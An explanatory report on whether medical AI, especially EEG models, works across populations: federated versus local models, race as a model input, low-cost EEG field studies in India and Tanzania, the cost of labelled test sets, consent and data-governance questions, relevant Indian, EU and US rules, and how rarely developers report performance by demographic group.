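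Federated learning solves a legal problem more than a scientific one. If the server weights hospitals by their number of recordings, a Pakistani hospital with 300 will have a tenth of the influence of an American one with 3,000. The model updates that hospitals send can also reveal some information about individual patients unless engineers add more protection. Yang, Soltan and Clifton point out that hospitals must agree to take part at the same time, although they often record data differently and use different computer systems.

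Training on data from more hospitals doesn't necessarily improve a model if the hospitals' data don't match. In the English COVID-19 study, a network trained on pooled records from all four hospital groups had a lower AUROC at three of the four test sites than networks borrowed unchanged from a single group, and about the same at the other. The team had processed each site's data separately, as a federated project often would. Pooled training is a rough guide to what federated learning can achieve, since it uses the same data with fewer obstacles.

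### One global model or many local ones?

Supporters of a global model argue that small hospitals have too few patients and engineers to maintain their own models. A shared model also needs fewer full evaluations. If each test requires about 196 ill patients, 100 hospitals with 100 different models would need nearly 20,000 ill patients. Equipment changes add to the work. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends a comprehensive new validation when a laboratory introduces a new model of slide scanner.

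Some models do work well in new populations. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* cites one that was trained in Singapore to detect diabetic eye disease and remained effective in Zambia. The Mayo ECG model detected nearly all the weak hearts among the Nigerian patients tested.

Supporters of local models reply that nobody can know in advance which models will work in a new population. The Oxford COVID-19 model worked at four English hospital groups but performed close to chance in Hanoi. A developer's assurance that a model is fair may not hold elsewhere either, and in their X-ray study, Yang and colleagues question whether a single model can be fair in every setting.

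The two sides agree more than they seem to, because even a global model needs local testing, which Suleman and colleagues call essential before clinical use. The evidence favours starting with a shared model and changing as little as possible. If the model ranks local patients well, the hospital can adjust its scores or threshold, which requires data from few patients and is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning makes sense when the ranking is poor and the hospital has labelled data from enough patients to train on some and test on others. A hospital with labelled data from only 30 patients should probably use it all for testing.

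### Should ethnicity be a model input?

Doctors have already debated whether to adjust lung tests for race. A spirometer measures how much air someone can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the amount expected for a person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many of the equations used to calculate the expected amount also included race and gave lower values for Black patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations instead.

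Suppose the old equations predict 4.3 litres for a white man and 3.7 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the race-neutral equation predicts 4.0 for both. A Black man who blows out 3.1 litres goes from 84% of the predicted amount to 78%. If doctors treat anything below 80% as impaired, his result changes from normal to impaired. A white man who blows out 3.4 litres goes from 79% to 85%, so his result changes from impaired to normal.

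Supporters of the change argue that part of the average difference comes from poverty, polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood. An equation that treats the difference as normal can hide disease, so people miss out on treatment or disability payments. Critics reply that part of the difference may reflect body proportions. In that case, neutral equations will label some healthy Black people as impaired. Those people could then lose a job, or a surgeon could be less willing to operate on them. Measuring accuracy against the label "impaired" cannot settle this, because the label depends on the equation. Comparing how well the equations predict breathlessness or death would be more informative.

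The same arguments apply to AI models. Leaving ethnicity out can make predictions worse if the correct answer differs between groups, as it does for warfarin doses. Ethnicity may also still affect the predictions, since networks can detect race in an X-ray. But ethnicity is usually a proxy for something else. About one in ten Asian patients lacks the warfarin gene variant that is common in that group, so a model that uses ethnicity instead of the gene will be wrong about them. Yang and colleagues argue that a model should rely on a characteristic only to the extent that it affects the disease. They add that race often acts indirectly, for example through income, and that its effect can vary by place and over time. An adjustment learned from Asian Americans may therefore be wrong for patients in Pakistan.

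Where possible, developers should replace ethnicity as an input with the underlying cause of the difference, such as the gene variant for warfarin dosing or skin tone for oximeter readings. For EEG models, age is a much better input than ethnicity, which has no established effect on the signal when age and equipment are the same. Hospitals should record ethnicity even if the model doesn't use it, so that researchers can compare the model's errors between groups.

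## How can the missing recordings be collected, and who requires them?

Newly trained field workers in India and Tanzania have recorded EEGs from thousands of people for less than $50 each, so cost alone doesn't explain the shortage of non-Western recordings. But these recordings come from the general population and lack the diagnoses needed to test a clinical model. Few rules require developers to collect recordings with diagnoses. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028 and cover only products used in the EU.

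### A field study in India and Tanzania

*EEG Data Quality in Large-Scale Field Studies in India and Tanzania* describes a project by two universities and Sapien Labs, an American non-profit. In 30 weeks, its teams recorded EEGs from 7,933 people, from office workers to Hadzabe hunter-gatherers. Participants rested for three minutes with their eyes closed and three with them open, solved visual puzzles, and answered questions about their health and daily lives.

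The project trained 12 field workers in each country, none of whom had used an EEG before. They watched demonstrations for a day, practised in pairs for two days, and then spent a week recording 10 to 15 people each in villages and offices, discussing problems every evening. The project hired only trainees who met its standards for speed and signal quality, and 93% did. In Haryana, Bhavnani and colleagues used only one day of classroom training, but their headset held its electrodes in fixed positions, so there was less to learn.

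The wireless headset in the larger study had room for 32 electrodes, but the teams used only 16 because using all 32 more than doubled the set-up time and made people more likely to leave. If a braided bun covered one of the standard positions, the worker could move that electrode to an approved spare position.

Software checked a short test signal before each session, and recording began only if the signal passed. Every evening the workers and their supervisors received a report on missing electrodes and poor signals, broken down by team and by device. Caps stretch and electrodes collect residue, and a cap lasts 50 to 100 sessions, or two to four weeks at the study's pace. Without the breakdown by device, a supervisor might blame a worker for poor signals caused by a worn-out cap.

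Two or three workers with one headset recorded about 26 people a week. A local manager in each area recruited participants, obtained permits and made sure people arrived on time, so the workers were seldom idle. This is largely how the project kept costs below $50 a person. A large American study of child brain development costs $41 million a year for about 11,000 children, or roughly $3,700 per child each year, although it uses MRI scanners and does far more tests.

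### Were the recordings as good as laboratory ones?

The team compared recordings from its first 5,831 participants with three open laboratory datasets, using two automatic methods to find bad channels. In eyes-closed recordings, the first method flagged 3.9% of channels in India and 1.9% in Tanzania, compared with 1.6% or less in two of the laboratory datasets. The second flagged 5% to 6% in the field and 6% to 7% in the laboratories. The first method found fewer bad two-second segments in the field recordings than in two of the laboratory datasets, but more than in the third.

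These results are encouraging, but both methods mainly detect channels or segments that differ from the rest of the same recording, so a recording that was equally noisy throughout could pass. The alpha rhythm slowed with age, as in other studies, which is better evidence that the headsets picked up brain activity.

Quality also varied within India. In winter, the first method flagged 12% of channels in indoor recordings around Delhi but 2% in Tamil Nadu, in the south. The second method showed hardly any difference between the regions. Anyone comparing brain activity between them should check that a few noisy electrodes aren't causing the result.

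### Field recordings and hospital archives

The field recordings can't be used to test whether a model detects disease. Participants reported their own medical conditions, no doctor examined them for the study, and no neurologist labelled the EEGs. If one person in 200 has epilepsy, about 40 of the 7,933 participants have it, and the data identify only those who knew and reported it. The six minutes of resting EEG are also much shorter than a routine hospital recording, and the headset has fewer channels than most hospital machines.

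The recordings are more useful for pretraining and for learning what is normal at each age in South Asia and mainland Africa, two regions that the HarMNqEEG norms leave out. Researchers can also compare Indians with Tanzanians, because the recordings in both countries were made with the same headset and procedure.

Sapien Labs' *Centers for Human Brain And Mind* page offers sample recordings from more than 2,000 people on OpenNeuro, a public archive. That is about a quarter of the number of people recorded in the first 30 weeks. The team planned to release all the data on its own platform, Brainbase, by the end of 2025.

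Recordings can also come from hospital archives. Temple University Hospital's holds more than 60,000 EEGs made since 2002, according to *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*, a page by ISIP, the laboratory that distributes them. The patients had a medical reason for the test, and many of the recordings come with a neurologist's report. But hospitals record EEGs to treat patients, so the equipment, length and quality vary, and a report may cover only what the referring doctor asked about.

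A hospital in Lucknow could combine the two approaches. Its technicians already record patients on clinical machines. If they also adopted the field study's daily quality reports and noted the device, cap and reference for every EEG, researchers could use the resulting archive to distinguish equipment problems from differences between patients.

### What would a labelled test set cost?

By the earlier sample-size calculation, a test needs about 1,000 people if 20% of them are ill, or about 6,500 in a village survey where 3% are ill. The cost estimates below rest on these assumptions:

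- A new recording costs $50, as in the field study. Converting an old hospital file and removing the patient's name costs $5.
- Two neurologists spend ten minutes each on every EEG, and a third does the same for the 15% on which they disagree. Their time costs $30 an hour, a guess at Indian hospital pay.
- Checking each patient's diagnosis six months later costs $10.
- Data management and ethical review cost $30,000 in total.

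| | New recordings at a hospital | Existing hospital recordings | Village survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,500 |
| Recording or conversion | $50,000 | $5,000 | $325,000 |
| Neurologists' labels | $11,000 | $11,000 | $70,000 |
| Follow-up | $10,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 |
| Management and ethics | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $101,000 | $56,000 | $490,000 |

Labeling is the least certain cost. At $150 an hour, which is closer to American pay, the new hospital set would cost about $144,000. Marking every spike and seizure takes much longer than judging the recording as a whole. If it took two hours per EEG, the total would be about $219,000 even at Indian rates. Comparing two countries would require a set like this from each.

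Even the higher cost figures are modest for a company that sells medical software. Finding neurologists with enough time, about 360 hours for 1,000 recordings, may be harder than finding the money.

### Asking families for permission

Families in rural Haryana were wary of EEGs at first because they had never seen one. Mothers often didn't want to agree before talking to their husbands, who were away at work. Bhavnani and colleagues had their workers include grandparents in the conversation, let people handle the headset, show short videos and leave an illustrated leaflet for the fathers. Only nine of 1,265 families then refused the EEG, fearing it might harm the brain, but 259 of the three-year-olds refused the headset or took it off.

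In *From the lab to the field*, Lockwood Estrin, Bhavnani and colleagues (2023) found similar attitudes in Delhi, where they tested 40 young children in community centres and interviewed eight mothers and grandmothers. Including the wider family in the decision made it easier to take part. The main barriers were travel and time, and the project sent a driver to collect families who needed one. In the India and Tanzania study, workers read the consent form aloud to people who couldn't read and accepted a thumbprint as a signature.

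A family that agrees to a recording hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train a commercial model on it. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that labels once limited what a dataset could be used for. Recordings labelled for seizures were used to build seizure detectors, which patients could more or less foresee. A foundation model can be trained without labels, so the same recordings could help build a product that monitors employees' attention at work.

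Research participants have objected to unexpected uses of their samples before. Hanley and colleagues cite the case of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona, whose members gave blood for diabetes research. Scientists later also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins.

Removing names may not fully protect people, because an EEG can identify a person much as a fingerprint does. A headset company might be able to use a customer's recordings to find that person in a public epilepsy archive. Researchers have shown that attacks of this general kind work on some EEG classifiers, but have not yet shown this for brain foundation models.

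Hanley and colleagues want consent forms for new recordings to mention general-purpose training, commercial use and uses outside medicine. They suggest that developers who combine datasets with different conditions follow the strictest ones for now. This would respect what people agreed to, but it could make the geographic imbalance worse. If an Indian hospital allows only non-commercial research and Temple allows any use, the easiest way for a company to comply is to leave out the Indian patients.

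### Who profits from the recordings?

Companies already build products on public archives. Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets and market research, trained a model on the Temple recordings and its own data, according to Hanley and colleagues. Emotiv also made the headsets used in the field studies in Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Tanzania, although that doesn't mean it received or used the recordings from those studies.

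Patients can't usually claim a share of the profits as owners. In 1990, California's highest court ruled that a patient had no property rights in the cells that researchers removed and turned into a lucrative product. Copyright doesn't help either, since a brain recording isn't a creative work. Hanley and colleagues argue that contributors should still get something in return, but they oppose paying individuals as the normal arrangement because it could push poor people into selling data they would rather keep private.

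Individual payments would also be small. If a company earned $10 million from a model and gave 5% to the 10,000 people whose recordings trained it, each person would get $50. The same $500,000 would pay for about five labelled hospital test sets of the kind estimated above, which would do more for future patients in those countries.

Hanley and colleagues suggest other returns for whole communities or institutions, such as cheaper products in poor countries, free access for researchers and shared computing facilities. They want developers to state these commitments in terms that outsiders can check. An Indian hospital could make them a condition of its licence. Several hospitals negotiating together would have more bargaining power, since a developer can easily do without any one of them.

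Controls on access can create another inequality. A committee that reviews every request may prevent misuse, but the paperwork is easier for a rich university with lawyers and administrators than for a small clinic in Nigeria without them. A hospital that wants local researchers to benefit could give them a simpler application process.

### What Indian data law allows

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers data that could identify a person. Its implementing rules were published in November 2025, and organisations have until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. Consent must be specific and informed, so consent to "future research" may be too vague for a company that plans to sell a model.

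The Act exempts research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about the particular people in it and the researchers meet certain standards. The exemption seems to suit an academic archive of EEGs. It is less clear whether a company that trains a commercial model is doing research, because the Act doesn't define "research".

The Act lets data leave India unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country, so it doesn't prevent a hospital in Lucknow from sharing recordings with a university in Philadelphia. Health research with foreign partners may also need approval from a health ministry committee. A cautious hospital could instead keep the recordings and run the foreign team's model on its own computers. That would allow external validation but not pretraining on pooled data.

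American health-privacy rules bind hospitals, but they stop applying to a recording once the hospital has removed the identifying details and released it. Hanley and colleagues note that newer state laws on brain data mostly cover consumer devices and leave out hospital archives and open research data.

### Binding rules

The EU AI Act sets the most direct legal requirement on where training data come from. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative for its purpose and to take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must approve it. A company that trained an EEG model only in Philadelphia would therefore have to explain why its data suit patients in Germany. The Act requires this only as far as the product's purpose demands, so the company might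 argue that epileptic spikes look the same everywhere.

The requirement isn't in force for medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

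Even that date may not hold for medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting them from most of the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the EU is also revising its medical device law, and Taylor Wessing expects the exemption to come up again during that revision (*AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The industry association MedTech Europe calls the revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

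Article 10 would do little for patients in South Asia. It covers products sold in the EU, wherever the company is based, but not a European company's sales in Pakistan. It therefore gives developers a reason to collect data from more Europeans, who are already much better represented, and perhaps from Europeans of South Asian descent.

India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 require a company to get a licence before selling diagnostic software and to show that the software is safe and works as intended. They contain no general requirement to report results by region or ethnic group, though a regulator could add one.

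In February 2026, India's health ministry launched BODH, a platform where developers can benchmark health AI on Indian data without receiving the data. This could solve part of the privacy problem. BODH would help test EEG models only if hospitals contributed labelled EEGs, and developers aren't required to use it.

### Voluntary guidance

In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance recommending that companies making AI-enabled devices describe the patients in their training and test data and report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Like the agency's pulse-oximeter draft, it won't bind companies even when final, although ignoring it can slow approval. It is meant to protect American patients, so a company could follow it fully without testing anyone in Asia or Africa.

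The World Health Organization's 2023 advice to regulators applies to every country but is not binding. It encourages regulators to have developers report the sex, race and ethnicity of the people in their training data and deliberately make the data representative. A country with few staff to review medical software could copy these recommendations into its own rules.

STANDING Together, an international group of researchers, patients and health organisations, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. The group recommends that dataset creators record who is included, who is missing and how they assigned labels such as ethnicity. It also recommends that developers check how their model performs in the groups most at risk of harm and state where the data are too limited to tell. For EEG datasets, the recommendations for creators may matter more, since few public biosignal datasets report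 race or ethnicity.

### What developers report

Few developers or independent researchers publish results by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. The table shows how many studies reported the number of patients in each group, and how many of those also reported performance by group.

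| Characteristic | Relevant studies | Gave patient numbers | Also gave performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 | 59 |
| Age group | 545 | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 | 8 |

392 studies gave patient numbers for at least one of these characteristics, and 77 of them also gave results by group. Newer studies were somewhat more likely to describe their patients, but not significantly more likely to report performance by group. Manufacturer funding made no clear difference. Voluntary recommendations therefore seem to have had little effect on published results so far, though the search ended in November 2024, before the final version of STANDING Together appeared.

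Walston and colleagues also calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have, given the overall figure:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

The lowest possible sensitivity for a group assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. One widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and 47% of the patients were women. If all the missed cases were women, its sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, as Asian patients typically did in the studies that reported ethnicity, sensitivity could be zero. The real gap is very unlikely to be so large, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

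Publishing the missing breakdowns would be of limited help because many of the studies are too small. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software and found that 14 probably had too few patients to compare even men with women. In one dataset, where 10% of patients had tuberculosis, that comparison needed about 2,800 people, but the dataset had 1,232. Comparisons involving ethnic minorities would need even larger datasets.

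Regulators' own documents are no more informative. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* found that the documents for only 3.6% of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023 gave patients' race or ethnicity. In almost a quarter of submissions for AI devices, the company said it had done no clinical performance study, according to a later review summarised by RAPS (2025). AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports that, of the FDA summaries for 24 devices that help assess dementia, mostly by measuring brain scans, only two included results from outside patients.

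Companies may have more complete results than they publish, since neither American nor European approval requires them to make their evidence public. A hospital in Lahore that is considering a product can't use those results unless the company shares them, so it could ask for them before buying. It could also refuse to pay until the product had passed a test on local patients.

The hospital should ask how a product performs on different makes of scanner, as well as in different groups of patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products approved in Japan that it examined, but three had results by make of scanner. One of these, which looks for lung nodules, detected 65% of them on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.
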